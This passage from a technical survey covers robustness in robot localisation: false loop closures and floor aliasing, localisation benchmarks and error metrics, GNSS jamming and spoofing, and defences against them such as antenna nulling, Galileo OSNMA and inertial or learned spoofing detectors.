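where $\phi$ is the penalty for switching the closure off. For a given residual, the best setting is $s = \phi/(\phi + r^2)$, so a large residual makes $s$ almost zero. The folded corridor has a total cost of about 9,600. With $\phi = 1$, switching off the false closure costs less than 1 and restores the corridor to 50 metres. Only loop closures have switches, so odometry keeps its full weight.

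A pairwise consistency check removes false closures before the solver runs. Suppose a robot drives along the same straight corridor twice, in the same direction. Closure A matches the 1,000-metre point on its route with the 100-metre point, and closure B matches 1,020 with 120. The robot moved 20 metres between A and B on both passes, so they agree. Closure C matches 1,010 with 160. The robot moved 10 metres between A and C on one pass and 60 on the other, so at least one of them must be wrong.

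The software checks every pair in this way and keeps the largest group in which all closures agree with one another. The check depends mainly on odometry over the short distances between closures, so it can work even after considerable drift has built up over a long route. Software can also use the check when merging maps from several robots. But finding the largest group can take a long time when there are many closures.

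How many false matches these methods tolerate depends on how the false matches are distributed. Suppose only three of the ten measurements give 0 metres and the other seven are false, but those seven are all more than six metres apart. The truncated loss is still lowest at 0, where it is 63, compared with 81 at any false position. If six false measurements all give 50 metres and four correct ones give 0, the truncated loss is lowest at 50. A method that tolerates 70 per cent of false matches when they are scattered may therefore fail at 60 per cent when they all give the same position.

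### A building with identical floors

Identical floors produce false matches that agree with one another. Suppose a robot takes a lift up one floor, a rise of four metres. Inside the closed lift, the lidar scans the same walls and detects no motion. The IMU estimates a rise of four metres, with a standard deviation of one metre. After the robot leaves the lift, its software matches 20 places on the new floor to the corresponding places on the old one, creating 20 false loop closures.

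Checking pairwise consistency does not help, because the distance between any two doors is the same on both floors. All 20 closures are consistent with each other and form the largest group. The eigenvalues also look normal, since corners and doorways determine the position in every direction.

The truncated loss fails too. Placing the robot on the old floor contradicts the IMU by four standard deviations, which adds 16 to the objective (assuming the software does not also truncate the IMU's error). If each false closure adds at most 9, rejecting one adds less than contradicting the IMU, but rejecting two adds 18, so two false closures are enough to put the robot on the wrong floor. Switchable constraints with $\phi = 1$ fail only when there are about 16. Graduated non-convexity can make the objective's minimum easier to find, but here that minimum puts the robot on the wrong floor. Tuna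 and colleagues similarly point out that neither robust losses nor methods that certify a solution as the global optimum solve aliasing.

A barometer can supply independent evidence. Air pressure falls by about 12 pascals per metre near the ground, or nearly 50 pascals between these floors. If the barometer measures the rise with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, placing the robot on the old floor adds a penalty of 400, which exceeds the 180 for rejecting all 20 closures. But if the robot keeps exploring and collects 50 false closures, the penalty for rejecting them is 450, and the wrong floor again has the lower total penalty.

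The calculation is wrong because it treats 50 matches as independent evidence, although all result from the same floor plan. One remedy is to limit the total penalty for rejecting all matches between the same two areas. If that limit is 9, the IMU alone can keep the robot on the correct floor. The limit also weakens correct closures, so the software may reject a whole group of them when the odometry has drifted further than its assumed uncertainty allows.

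Without a barometer or another measurement that distinguishes the two floors, the software can keep both as possibilities, as Monte Carlo localisation does, until the robot reads a room number on a door. Averaging them would place a ground robot at an impossible height, two metres above the lower floor.

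## How robustness is measured

The results so far come from very different tests, including driving through theatrical fog, walking through an abandoned mine and aligning scans in simulated corridors. Most robustness tests follow one of three designs. In a corruption benchmark, researchers add preset amounts of fog, blur or noise to a clean recording and run every system on the altered copies. In a stress test, they increase a disturbance until the system fails, so the result is the most disturbance the system can tolerate instead of a score. In a field test, they use recordings from real smoke, darkness or tunnels.

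Field recordings contain effects nobody thought to simulate, but researchers can't vary the conditions afterwards. If a system fails on a recording of fog at night, they can't tell whether the fog or the darkness caused the failure, or whether the system would have coped with twice the visibility. They can test both with altered recordings, provided the added fog affects the software as real fog does.

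### Trajectory error and coverage

The usual score for localisation is the absolute trajectory error (ATE). The evaluation software shifts and rotates the whole estimated path to fit the true path as closely as possible, then computes the root-mean-square distance between them:

$$\text{ATE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert p_i - (R\,\hat p_i + t)\rVert^2}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the true position at time $i$, $\hat p_i$ is the estimate, and $R$ and $t$ are the best-fitting rotation and shift. This alignment removes any constant heading error at the start, although in the Subterranean Challenge such an error could lose a team its points. Averaging can also hide a short but dangerous error, as with the two rescue drones. If a drone's estimate is off by 0.1 metres for ten minutes, except for half a second when it is off by 5 metres, the ATE is only 0.18 metres.

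A system can also get a better ATE by stopping early. Suppose two drones fly the same ten-minute route at constant speed, and both position estimates drift by half a centimetre per second. One drone finishes with an error of 3 metres and an ATE of about 1.7 metres (ignoring alignment). The other loses tracking after two minutes, when its error is 0.6 metres, and gets an ATE of about 0.35 metres.

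Lim, Chong and Ling (2026) report in *DL-VINS-Factory* that, near the end of a recording in a dark cavern, the camera stood still in front of a seated person, whose movements threw off several position estimates. One system had an ATE of 16.4 metres over the full 807 seconds, and 0.92 metres after the team cut the last 67 seconds. They made the cut to isolate the cause, but a system that stopped working where the cut was made would have had the lower ATE without any cut.

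The coverage ratio makes early stops visible. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Visual-Inertial Odometry in Subterranean Environments*, define it as

$$C = \frac{d_{\text{tracked}}}{d_{\text{total}}},$$

the distance travelled before the estimator fails, divided by the length of the route. The two drones above have ratios of 1 and 0.2. Zhu and colleagues also add a drift penalty of 0.025 metres per second for the missing part of a run. This seems too lenient. If the penalty grows steadily over a recording of average length in their study, about 165 seconds, a system that fails at the start gets an error of roughly 2.4 metres. That is less than half the error of 5.5 metres that they report for one system when they covered part of its camera image.

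Relative loss compares a system's performance under corruption with its performance on clean data. For an error $E$, it is $(E_{\text{corrupted}} - E_{\text{clean}})/E_{\text{clean}}$. This measure can make a poor system look robust. In a test by Hefny, Dantu and Ko (2026), in *SLAM Adversarial Lab*, heavy simulated dirt on the lens raised ORB-SLAM3's error from 0.010 to 0.060 metres, a relative loss of 484 per cent, and DROID-SLAM's from 0.114 to 0.121 metres, a loss of 6 per cent. ORB-SLAM3 was still twice as accurate with the dirt, though it had the advantage of a depth camera.

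### Field recordings from SubT-MRS

*SubT-MRS Dataset* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 500 hours of recordings over 100 kilometres, including data collected over three years of the Subterranean Challenge. Flying, legged and wheeled robots made the recordings in over 30 scenes, with conditions that include smoke, dust, snow, darkness and featureless corridors.

The team estimated the robots' true paths by aligning their lidar scans with a survey of the sites, made with a laser scanner accurate to 2 millimetres, and adding odometry and IMU data. In a featureless corridor, the scans fit the survey equally well at many positions along its length, so the reference path has to depend on odometry there and is probably least certain in some of the hardest places.

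The dataset was the basis of a 2023 SLAM competition with 29 submissions. The organisers chose five winners for lidar and four for cameras, but no entry met the criteria in the sensor-fusion track, where both kinds of data were degraded. The most accurate lidar entry took 51 seconds per iteration, and the most accurate camera entry took 183 seconds. The lidar runner-up was much more practical because it took 0.125 seconds per iteration and its error was only 13 per cent higher than that of the most accurate lidar entry.

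The organisers also introduced a robustness score based on velocity, because a robot's controller uses velocity directly. For a given error tolerance, precision $P$ is the share of estimated velocities within the tolerance, and recall $Q$ measures how much of the true path those estimates cover. The two combine as $F_1 = 2PQ/(P+Q)$. A system that estimates velocity perfectly for half the route and then stops has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an $F_1$ of 0.67. The final score averages $F_1$ over a range of tolerances.

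| Lidar team | Sequences in the error average | Mean ATE | Position robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | 12 | 0.588 m | 0.516 |
| Weitong | 12 | 0.663 m | 0.471 |
| Zhong | 8 | 1.209 m | 0.276 |
| Kim | 12 | 3.825 m | 0.479 |
| Yibin | 12 | 4.312 m | 0.440 |

Zhong's team has the third-lowest mean error only because the average leaves out four sequences for which the team has no error figure. Its robustness score is by far the lowest. Kim's team moves up to second place when ranked by robustness score, because three simulated sequences account for almost 90 per cent of its total error, and one bad sequence can reduce the average robustness score by at most a twelfth.

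A velocity score, however, can understate a lasting position error. If a robot accepts a false loop closure and its position estimate jumps to the wrong corridor, the velocity error is large only at the jump. Afterwards the velocity estimate can be correct even though the position estimate is still wrong.

Lim and colleagues ran nine combinations of keypoint detector and tracking method on five of the dataset's camera sequences. Eight used learned detectors and one was a classical baseline. With a limit of 160 keypoints per image, every combination lost track in the smoke-filled room, so none completed all five sequences.

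This result depends partly on the keypoint limit. With 256 keypoints, the best combination got through the smoke with an error of 1.45 metres. It used optical flow, which follows small image patches from frame to frame and can use whatever structure is still visible. Matching keypoints by learned descriptions still did not work reliably. LET-NET, an entry from the 2023 competition, had results on all five sequences with only 150 keypoints, so the failure does not show that current methods cannot handle them. On a sequence with flashing lights, however, the best new combination had an error of 0.15 metres, compared with 2.34 for LET-NET.

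### A stress test underground

Zhu and colleagues tested four systems that combine cameras with an IMU: AirSLAM, OpenVINS, ORB-SLAM3 and SchurVINS. They selected eight sequences of active walking, about 22 minutes in total, from CERBERUS's legged-robot recordings. They varied nine sensor parameters one at a time, at 11 levels each. Four parameters were the biases and noise levels of the accelerometer and gyroscope. Three described the camera (focal length, image centre and lens distortion), and two described its rotation and position relative to the IMU.

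OpenVINS diverged once accelerometer bias or noise passed about 2.5 times its baseline, which for bias is about 0.25 m/s². The next level tested was 6.3 times the baseline, so the exact limit could lie anywhere between the two.

Among the other systems, ORB-SLAM3 tolerated IMU errors well but lost accuracy when the focal length or image centre was wrong. AirSLAM and SchurVINS needed an accurate estimate of the rotation between camera and IMU, and SchurVINS diverged with even small misalignments.

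Zhu and colleagues attribute OpenVINS's sensitivity to its filter, which can't go back and correct early errors, whereas ORB-SLAM3 repeatedly re-estimates recent positions. This explanation is plausible, but the systems differ in many other ways, so testing it would require changing only the estimator.

The team also covered the centre of the image with artificial masks to imitate people and equipment passing through a narrow tunnel. The masks covered 3 to 90 per cent of the image and moved at different speeds. The team did not include SchurVINS in this test. OpenVINS had its largest error, 5.54 metres, with only 30 per cent of the image covered. The team attributes this to points on the moving mask forming a consistent group, which the software mistakes for part of the surroundings.

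ORB-SLAM3's error stayed between 0.04 and 0.15 metres even when masks covered 90 per cent of the image. The masks left a clean border, while smoke can degrade the whole image, so this result does not show that ORB-SLAM3 can handle 90 per cent smoke. In the SubT-MRS smoke room, a competition entry based on ORB-SLAM3 had an error of 5.37 metres.

### What one-at-a-time testing misses

Varying nine parameters one at a time at 11 levels takes 99 settings, while testing every combination would take about 2.4 billion. Varying one at a time is more practical, but real faults often occur together. A knock can shift the camera's position and rotation at once. Smoke hides visual features, so the estimator relies more on the IMU and can probably tolerate less IMU bias. The measured bias limit of 2.5 times baseline may therefore be too high for a smoky tunnel.

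Hefny and colleagues found that two disturbances interacted strongly on a driving sequence. Extreme rain alone raised the error of S3PO-GS from 1.10 to 1.35 metres, and dirt on the lens alone raised it to 1.46 metres. Together they raised it to about 3.8 metres, compared with the 1.7 metres or so expected if the effects simply added up. But for ORB-SLAM3 indoors, a cracked lens with dirt on it was hardly worse than the crack alone.

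A compromise is to test the parameters in pairs. The nine parameters form 36 pairs, and testing every pair with 11 levels per parameter requires 4,356 settings. This takes a lot of computing but is feasible for recordings of a few minutes, and it would reveal many of the interactions that single-parameter tests miss.

### Searching for the point of failure

*SLAM Adversarial Lab* expresses disturbances in physical units, such as fog visibility in metres and rain in millimetres per hour. The user defines failure, for example as an absolute trajectory error (ATE) above 1.5 metres. The software then uses bisection to find the severity at which failure begins. It starts with one severity that passes and one that fails, tests the midpoint, and repeats with the half that contains the change from pass to fail.

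For ORB-SLAM3 on a driving sequence with simulated night and fog, the search began with visibilities of 10 and 200 metres. Halving this 190-metre interval six times narrowed it to 3 metres, so the search took eight runs instead of the 37 that a step-by-step sweep would need. The error was 0.304 metres at a visibility of 24 metres and 28.255 metres at a visibility of 21 metres.

The physical change between those two settings is small. An object ten metres away keeps about 20 per cent of its contrast at the first visibility and 16 per cent at the second. The team's fixed levels included visibilities of 50 and 20 metres, which alone would have shown only that the failure lay somewhere between them. The search found a similarly narrow threshold for another system, Photo-SLAM, which had an error of 0.219 metres with 45 per cent of video frames missing and lost track with 47 per cent missing.

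Bisection assumes that a system which fails at one severity also fails at every higher one. OpenVINS's error peaked at 30 per cent occlusion, so this assumption may not hold. A search that found acceptable errors at both ends of the range would stop without testing the middle and miss such a peak. A few widely spaced trial runs before the search would reduce this risk.

Repeated runs matter too, because tiny numerical differences can decide the outcome when a system is close to failure. Lim and colleagues ran the same code and network weights on a workstation and on a small onboard computer. The median difference in error was only 6 per cent, but on one drone flight, one configuration had an error of 3.4 metres on the workstation and 0.6 metres on the onboard computer.

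### Corruption suites for object detection

Most robustness tests of object detectors use fixed corruption levels. *Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes KITTI-C, nuScenes-C and Waymo-C, which researchers created by applying 27 corruptions to three public driving datasets. The corruptions include weather, sensor noise, motion and misalignment between sensors. Robo3D is a similar suite for lidar alone, according to *MultiCorrupt* (2024). MultiCorrupt corrupts both lidar and camera data to test sensor fusion.

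Benchmarks with the same name can contain different tests. *Improving Batch Normalization with TTA for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (2024) uses a version of nuScenes-C with six corruptions at three levels, so its scores are not comparable with those from the 27-corruption version.

The main score is mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a detector finds most objects with few false alarms. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) defines relative robustness as the average score under corruption divided by the score on clean data, so a value of 1 means no loss.

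Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) report nuScenes-C results, averaged over five severity levels, in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*. RoboDistill is their own system.

| Detector | Sensors | Clean mAP | Snow | Fog | Reduced lidar field of view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 41.7 | 5.7 | 32.8 | – |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 43.8 | 20.8 |
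| RoboDistill | Both | 70.5 | 69.0 | 68.0 | 47.3 |

RoboDistill keeps 96 per cent of its score on clean data in fog, but only 67 per cent when the lidar loses part of its view. An average over all corruptions would hide this difference and give every corruption equal weight, however rare it is on the road.

Song and colleagues pretrained their image network on the same corruption types they used for testing, so its high scores on weather corruptions do not show how it would handle an unfamiliar disturbance. In KITTI-C rain, the pretraining raised the score from 56.8 to 86.8. The pretraining also added driving images, which may account for some of this gain.

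The severity levels have no physical units, so an operator cannot use a fog score of 68 to decide at what visibility to slow down or stop.

### Does synthetic fog predict real fog?

A common objection to these suites is that their simulated fog is too simple. *Fog-FWL* (2026) points out that common lidar models assume the same fog along every beam, so they leave out a patch of fog in front of one car. They also leave out light that the fog scatters onto an object and that then returns to the sensor.

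Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, trained detectors on 270,000 driving images, either clear or with simulated fog. They tested the detectors on simulated fog and on 1,140 photographs of real fog. The detectors trained with fog did better on simulated fog, but the detector trained on clear images did best on real fog, with an mAP of 0.0653 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training with fog of a single density gave 0.0630, and mixed densities gave 0.0590.

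This reversal supports the objection, because anyone relying on a synthetic benchmark would have chosen the wrong detector. But all three scores are far below the roughly 0.32 that the fog-trained detectors scored on simulated fog, and the real photographs came from a different region. Much of the drop may therefore have causes other than fog, which weakens the evidence.

More realistic-looking fog may not solve the problem. People judged Mohamed and Huang's fog more realistic than an older method's in 93 per cent of 440 comparisons. Yet when the team trained detectors on each kind of fog and then fine-tuned them on real fog, the scores were statistically indistinguishable, at 0.272 for the new fog and 0.279 for the old. *FogDrive* (2026) similarly found that standard image-quality scores do not predict how well a detector performs after software removes fog from the images.

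Synthetic fog can still be useful for training. Pretraining on it and then fine-tuning with a higher learning rate raised the score on real fog by up to 0.0117 over training on real fog alone, but this gain does not validate synthetic fog as a test. Validating it directly would require driving the same vehicle along the same route in clear air and in real fog, then comparing the measured loss with the loss the simulation predicts for that visibility.

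## Jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation

Interference with GNSS is often deliberate, unlike the sensing problems that fog, clutter and featureless corridors cause for robots. It is also relatively easy, because the signals are extremely weak when they reach the ground and the format of the civilian signals is public.

### How a receiver computes its position

Each satellite repeatedly transmits a known sequence of pulses, called its spreading code, along with data about its orbit and clock. The receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts it in time until it lines up with the incoming signal. The shift gives the signal's travel time, which the receiver multiplies by the speed of light to calculate its distance from the satellite. In the basic civilian GPS signal, a pulse lasts about a microsecond, during which light travels 293 metres. A receiver that lines up the codes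 to within 1 per cent of a pulse therefore measures the distance to within about three metres.

The measured distance, or pseudorange, includes the receiver's clock error. For satellite $i$ at position $s_i$, it is

$$\rho_i = \lVert x - s_i\rVert + c\,b,$$

where $x$ is the receiver's position, $b$ is its clock error and $c$ is the speed of light. Measurements from four satellites are enough to solve for $x$ and $b$. If all the signals arrive late by the same amount, only $b$ changes and the computed position stays the same.

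### Why the signal is easy to drown

Engineers add up a radio signal's gains and losses in decibels (dB), where every 10 dB is a factor of ten. They give power in dBW, which is decibels relative to one watt. A GPS satellite concentrates its signal on the Earth, so the signal is as strong there as if the satellite sent about 500 watts, or 27 dBW, in every direction. Spreading out over a distance $d$ weakens a signal of wavelength $\lambda$ by a factor of $(4\pi d/\lambda)^2$. At 21,000 kilometres and a wavelength of 19 centimetres, this is a loss of 183 dB. With roughly 4 dB of further losses in the atmosphere and antenna, the received power is

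$$27 - 183 - 4 = -160 \text{ dBW},$$

or a ten-thousandth of a trillionth of a watt. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Threats in UAV Navigation*, give the same figure for a weak signal at the antenna.

Thermal noise in a receiver with a bandwidth of 2 MHz is about −141 dBW, nearly 80 times as strong as the signal. The receiver can still find the signal because it has a copy of the code. Correlating one millisecond of the received signal with this copy strengthens the signal by about 33 dB relative to the noise, to 14 dB above it.

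If a one-watt transmitter ten kilometres away, with nothing in between, sends noise on the satellite's frequency, the noise loses only 116 dB on the way and arrives about 25,000 times as strong as the satellite's signal. Matching the code reduces that ratio by a factor of 2,000, but the noise is still about 12 times as strong as the signal, and the receiver loses the satellite.

### Jamming, spoofing and rebroadcasting

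Weaker jamming than in this example may leave the receiver working but with larger random errors. In spoofing, a transmitter sends imitation satellite signals, from which the receiver computes a false position. Zeng and colleagues point out that the open format of civilian signals makes it hard for a receiver to tell the imitation from the real signal.

Rebroadcasting, or meaconing, relays real satellite signals from another place. If one antenna three kilometres from the receiver relays all the signals, they share the same extra delay of about ten microseconds. The receiver therefore computes the position of the relay antenna, and the delay appears as a clock error.

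Losing a position is usually easier to handle than receiving a believable false one. A drone can switch to odometry, hover or land when jamming removes its GNSS position. But if spoofing shifts that position 200 metres east, the drone flies 200 metres west to correct an error that does not exist, and its reported uncertainty may stay small. According to the International Air Transport Association's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), airline crews notice jamming immediately, while spoofing sometimes triggers no cockpit warning and is the greater safety risk.

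Losing its position fix can still be serious for a robot. In *Detecting and Mitigating Attacks on GPS Devices*, Burbank, Greene and Kaabouch (2024) note that a human pilot can use a map, a compass or landmarks instead, or ask someone else. An uncrewed aircraft needs sensors and software on board to do the equivalent.

In *Analyzing the Effects of Detected GNSS Spoofing Patterns on an Aircraft*, Romano, Lo and colleagues (2026) simulated how a drone responds to spoofing patterns that occur around the world. The most common patterns make the receiver's reported position move in circles of various sizes and speeds. Some patterns made the simulated drone crash, and an independent source of heading helped prevent this. This is probably because a drone that infers its heading from GNSS motion will keep turning its heading estimate as the false position circles.

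### How much interference there is

According to IATA (2026), airlines reported 67 per cent more jamming events and 193 per cent more spoofing incidents in 2025 than in 2023.

Data that aircraft record automatically show a different trend. In IATA's flight-data programme, losses of the GPS signal rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024, but only to 57.1 in 2025. The 2025 figure is provisional and may rise as more records arrive. The programme does not yet measure spoofing, so these figures can level off while spoofing continues to grow.

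IATA (2025) counted 36,253 reported interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or 0.77 per 1,000 flights. The recorded rate of signal loss in those years was roughly 50 to 70 times as high. The reporting and recording programmes may cover different flights, and one period of interference can cause several losses, but a gap this large suggests that crews report only a small fraction of events. Part of the growth in reports may therefore reflect greater awareness.

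Zeng and colleagues cite more than 1,600 cases of interference that civil aviation reported in the Baltic region in the first half of 2024. ERR News' *GPS interference across the Baltic region is eroding satellite navigation reliability* describes continuing disruption around Estonia, Finland and Kaliningrad. Ivo Müürsepp of Tallinn University of Technology told the Estonian broadcaster that the source is probably a network of smaller jammers meant mainly to protect sites in Russia from drone attacks.

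Ships and aircraft in the Gulf experienced severe interference in 2026. *Navigating Without GPS*, a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that Iranian forces disrupted satellite navigation for more than 1,000 commercial ships on one day in March. Gaur's *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* describes maritime jamming during the early 2026 Middle East crisis as the most concentrated on record. IATA's list of affected airspace includes Kuwait, Bahrain, northern Iraq and north-western Iran.

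*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) mentions that spoofing near the Mexican border has also hampered the missions of US border-protection drones. These sources include no equivalent of the airlines' data programme for small drones, so the risk to a drone cannot be estimated directly from the aviation figures.

### What interference maps miss

Most public interference maps rely on ADS-B, the system by which aircraft broadcast their position, and an indication of its accuracy, at least several times a minute. Map-makers divide the world into cells and calculate the share of aircraft in each cell that reported poor accuracy. On the map that ERR News describes, red marks areas where more than 10 per cent of the aircraft passing through in the past 24 hours detected interference.

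Such an average can hide short episodes. If a jammer affects every aircraft for two hours and traffic is steady all day, only about 8 per cent of the day's aircraft report a problem, and the cell does not turn red.

Maps coloured by the navigation accuracy that aircraft report can also show interference in the wrong place. IATA found, in a sample of about 370,000 flights, that GNSS receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover after interference. An airliner covers about 400 kilometres in that time, so it may still report poor accuracy long after leaving the jammed area.

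Altitude limits what the maps can show about drones. Over smooth ground, an aircraft at 10,000 metres has a direct line to a ground transmitter up to about 410 kilometres away, while a drone at 100 metres has one only up to about 40 kilometres away. Hills and buildings shorten these distances further. A drone may therefore have good reception under a red cell. It may also have no reception in a cell where the map shows nothing because there is no air traffic.

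Spoofing causes a more basic problem for the public maps, because a spoofed receiver can report a false position while indicating good accuracy. The map then shows an apparently unaffected aircraft in the wrong place. IATA recommends the maps as a possible aid but has not validated their data.

### The New Mexico air ambulance crash

On 14 May 2026, an air ambulance flying from Roswell to collect a patient in Ruidoso, New Mexico, hit a mountain, killing all four people on board. The US military was jamming GPS in the area, and the crew's briefing had included a notice about the jamming. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the sequence of events.

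Shortly after midnight, the crew told the air traffic controller that the aircraft had lost GPS, and the controller gave them headings to fly. The crew first requested an approach based on satellite navigation, then one that uses radio beams from the airport. Three other aircraft also reported losing GPS. At the controllers' request, the military stopped jamming, and the aircraft's ADS-B records returned to their normal rate at 00:07.

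A minute later, the crew reported they could see Ruidoso, and the controller cleared them for a visual approach. At about 00:10, a supervisor told the military it could resume jamming. The aircraft crashed about five minutes later, on a clear but moonless night, in mountains that lay between it and the airport.

The preliminary report does not state a cause for the medical plane's crash. WTOP News' *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (2026), an Associated Press story, says that investigators will name one only in their final report, expected in 2027. *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), an Interagency Aviation Accident Prevention Bulletin, interprets the preliminary report to mean that jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. Investigators have so far established that the crew lost GPS during a jamming exercise and had switched to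 a visual approach before the crash, but not whether the jamming contributed to the crash.

The flight also shows that the effects of jamming can be uneven. During jamming, the interval between recorded ADS-B positions grew from two or three seconds to about a minute, but a separate GPS-based tracker on the aircraft recorded positions throughout the flight.

### Cancelling interference with several antennas

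A receiver with two or more antennas can reduce its sensitivity in the direction of a jammer, which engineers call nulling. The jammer's radio wave reaches one antenna slightly before the other, so the two copies have a phase difference $\phi$. The receiver shifts one copy to remove this difference and subtracts it from the other, which cancels the jammer. A satellite in another direction has a different phase difference $\psi$, and its power after the subtraction, relative to that at a single antenna, is

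$$4\sin^2\!\left(\frac{\psi-\phi}{2}\right).$$

This is zero for a satellite with the same phase difference as the jammer and up to four for others. If the receiver removes the jammer's phase difference with an error of one degree, about 1/3,300 of the interference remains, a reduction of 35 dB. The one-watt jammer in the earlier example was 25 dB above the receiver's noise, so it would then be 10 dB below the noise.

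A receiver with $N$ antennas can cancel interference from up to $N-1$ directions. An attacker with transmitters in more directions than that can still jam the receiver. A very strong jammer can also saturate the electronics behind each antenna, which distorts the signals before the receiver can subtract them.

Size is the main obstacle to using antenna arrays on small drones. Designers usually place the antennas about half a wavelength apart, or 9.5 centimetres, and each antenna needs its own electronics. Zeng and colleagues list payload and computing limits among the reasons large arrays are difficult to use on drones. Using several satellite systems and frequencies takes less space, but IATA questions its cost and its effectiveness against interference across the whole GNSS band.

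Using several antennas also helps detect spoofing. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so the phase difference between antennas varies from one satellite's signal to another. If a single transmitter imitates eight satellites, all eight signals come from the same direction and have the same phase difference.

### Authenticating the signal

Galileo, the European GNSS, has a free service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) that lets receivers check that navigation data came from its satellites. Each satellite sends its data with a short tag computed from the data and a secret key, then reveals the key later. An attacker can't compute a valid tag for false data until the key is public, and by then receivers no longer accept new data tagged with that key.

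The receiver must also verify the key. The operator generates the keys in a chain, in which applying a one-way function $H$ to each key gives the one before it:

$$K_{n-1} = H(K_n).$$

A receiver with one trusted key can check each later key by applying $H$ to it until the result matches the trusted one. Calculating the next secret key from a published one is practically impossible. The receiver gets its first trusted key with a digital signature from the operator.

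OSNMA makes it much harder to forge satellite orbits or clock data, but it does not protect the signal arrival times that the receiver also uses to compute its position. A rebroadcast signal contains valid data and valid tags, so it can still produce a false position if it arrives soon enough to pass the time check. Preventing this requires authenticating the spreading code or adding another check on the arrival times.

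Because the keys are delayed, the receiver also needs a rough independent estimate of the time, or it might accept data whose key is already public. It must wait for the key before it can verify new data. The service covers Galileo's signals and does not protect against jamming, which blocks the tags along with the rest of the signal.

### Comparing GNSS with the robot's own motion

A spoofer can't change the IMU's readings by imitating satellites, so the software can predict the robot's position from the IMU and compare it with the GNSS position. The software raises an alarm if the difference is larger than the expected errors would explain.

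Suppose a drone starts from a trusted position and speed, its GNSS error has a standard deviation of 3 metres, and its accelerometer bias has a standard deviation of 0.01 m/s², as large as the bias in the dead-reckoning example. After 10 seconds, the inertial error is negligible, and an alarm set at three standard deviations would detect a false shift of about 9 metres. After 60 seconds, the inertial error has grown to 18 metres, and a false shift must reach about 55 metres to trigger the alarm.

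Visual or lidar odometry gives a better reference over longer periods. If the drone flies at 10 m/s and its odometry drifts by 0.5 per cent of the distance travelled, the error after 60 seconds is 3 metres. The smallest detectable shift is then about 13 metres instead of 55.

These calculations assume that the inertial or odometry estimate stays separate from the GNSS data. Most state estimators combine them and use GNSS to correct their estimates of the robot's speed and the IMU's biases. A sudden jump in the GNSS position still produces a large difference between prediction and measurement, but a false position that moves slowly can pull the whole estimate with it and keep that difference small. This is one reason the survey on drone traffic management calls stealthy spoofing a difficult detection problem.

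### Learned detectors

A learned detector looks for patterns in how the measurements change instead of applying a fixed threshold. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses such a detector to find the slow shifts that simple checks tend to miss. Its neural network tracks how the mismatch between GNSS and the car's motion changes over time. On one dataset, it missed 4.3 per cent of spoofed samples and raised false alarms on 0.9 per cent of normal ones.

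The gain over simpler learned models was small. A temporal convolutional network, a standard model for time series, missed 4.4 per cent of spoofed samples on the same dataset, with a false-alarm rate of 1.1 per cent. On another dataset, the temporal convolutional network missed fewer spoofed samples than the new model, 1.7 per cent compared with 2.7, but had a higher false-alarm rate, 6.8 per cent compared with 3.2. Which is better depends on whether the car can respond to an alarm with little disruption, for instance by giving GNSS less weight, or has to stop.

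Uncrewed Systems Technology's *Securing GNSS with AI* describes a two-stage spoofing detector for drones. A fast model screens each short interval, then a slower set of models compares the reported position with one that a neural network predicted from the previous five seconds. The slower models raise an alarm only if a majority of them agree, which reduces false alarms. The test used 30,000 flight segments, half of them with false horizontal offsets of 10 to 100 metres. In the inertial example, a fixed threshold could already detect a sudden shift of about 9 metres, so it would be useful to compare the detector with such a check.

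Researchers at East Texas A&M University tested spoofing detectors that use no GPS data. *Researchers test AI to detect GPS spoofing in drones* (Harrison, 2026), a university press article, describes their dataset of 96 real drone flights. In 54 flights, researchers had spoofed the drone under controlled conditions, using a false position that was either fixed or changed over time. The other 42 flights were normal.

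The team compared eight models and set aside 22 whole flights for testing, because neighbouring seconds of one flight look so alike that a model could otherwise score well by recognising the flight. Models pretrained on large collections of other time series performed best. One of them, Chronos, used ten consecutive readings as input and scored 97.5 per cent on a measure that combines the share of abnormal sequences caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

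Since the models received no GPS data, they presumably detected the drone's reaction to a false position, such as a turn to correct a nonexistent error. A false position that causes only gentle manoeuvres might therefore be harder to detect. The 97.5 per cent figure is based on only 22 flights. Even if a detector classified all 22 correctly, its true error rate per flight could be as high as 13 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

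Alarms would also be less reliable where spoofing is rare. Suppose a detector catches 97.5 per cent of spoofed sequences and raises false alarms on 2.5 per cent of normal ones. If one sequence in 1,000 is spoofed, the detector will produce about 25 false alarms for every correct one. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay the warning. The team has so far tested the checks only on recorded flights and plans to run them during flight next.

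### Substitutes for satellite positions

Detecting jamming or spoofing lets the robot stop using GNSS, but does not give it a position. Once odometry has drifted too far, the robot needs an absolute reference, usually obtained by comparing its sensor measurements with a stored map. The Belfer Center paper compares several such methods and includes a browser-based simulation that switches between four of them.

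| Method | Target error in the simulation | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Matching camera images | About 6 m | Cloud, changes of light or season |
| Matching terrain height | About 28 m | Flat or featureless ground |
| Matching the magnetic field | About 95 m | No detailed map |
| Inertial navigation alone | No upper limit | Time |
| Other radio signals | Not included | Jamming, destroyed transmitters |

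The errors are design targets, and the paper warns that they do not validate any real equipment.

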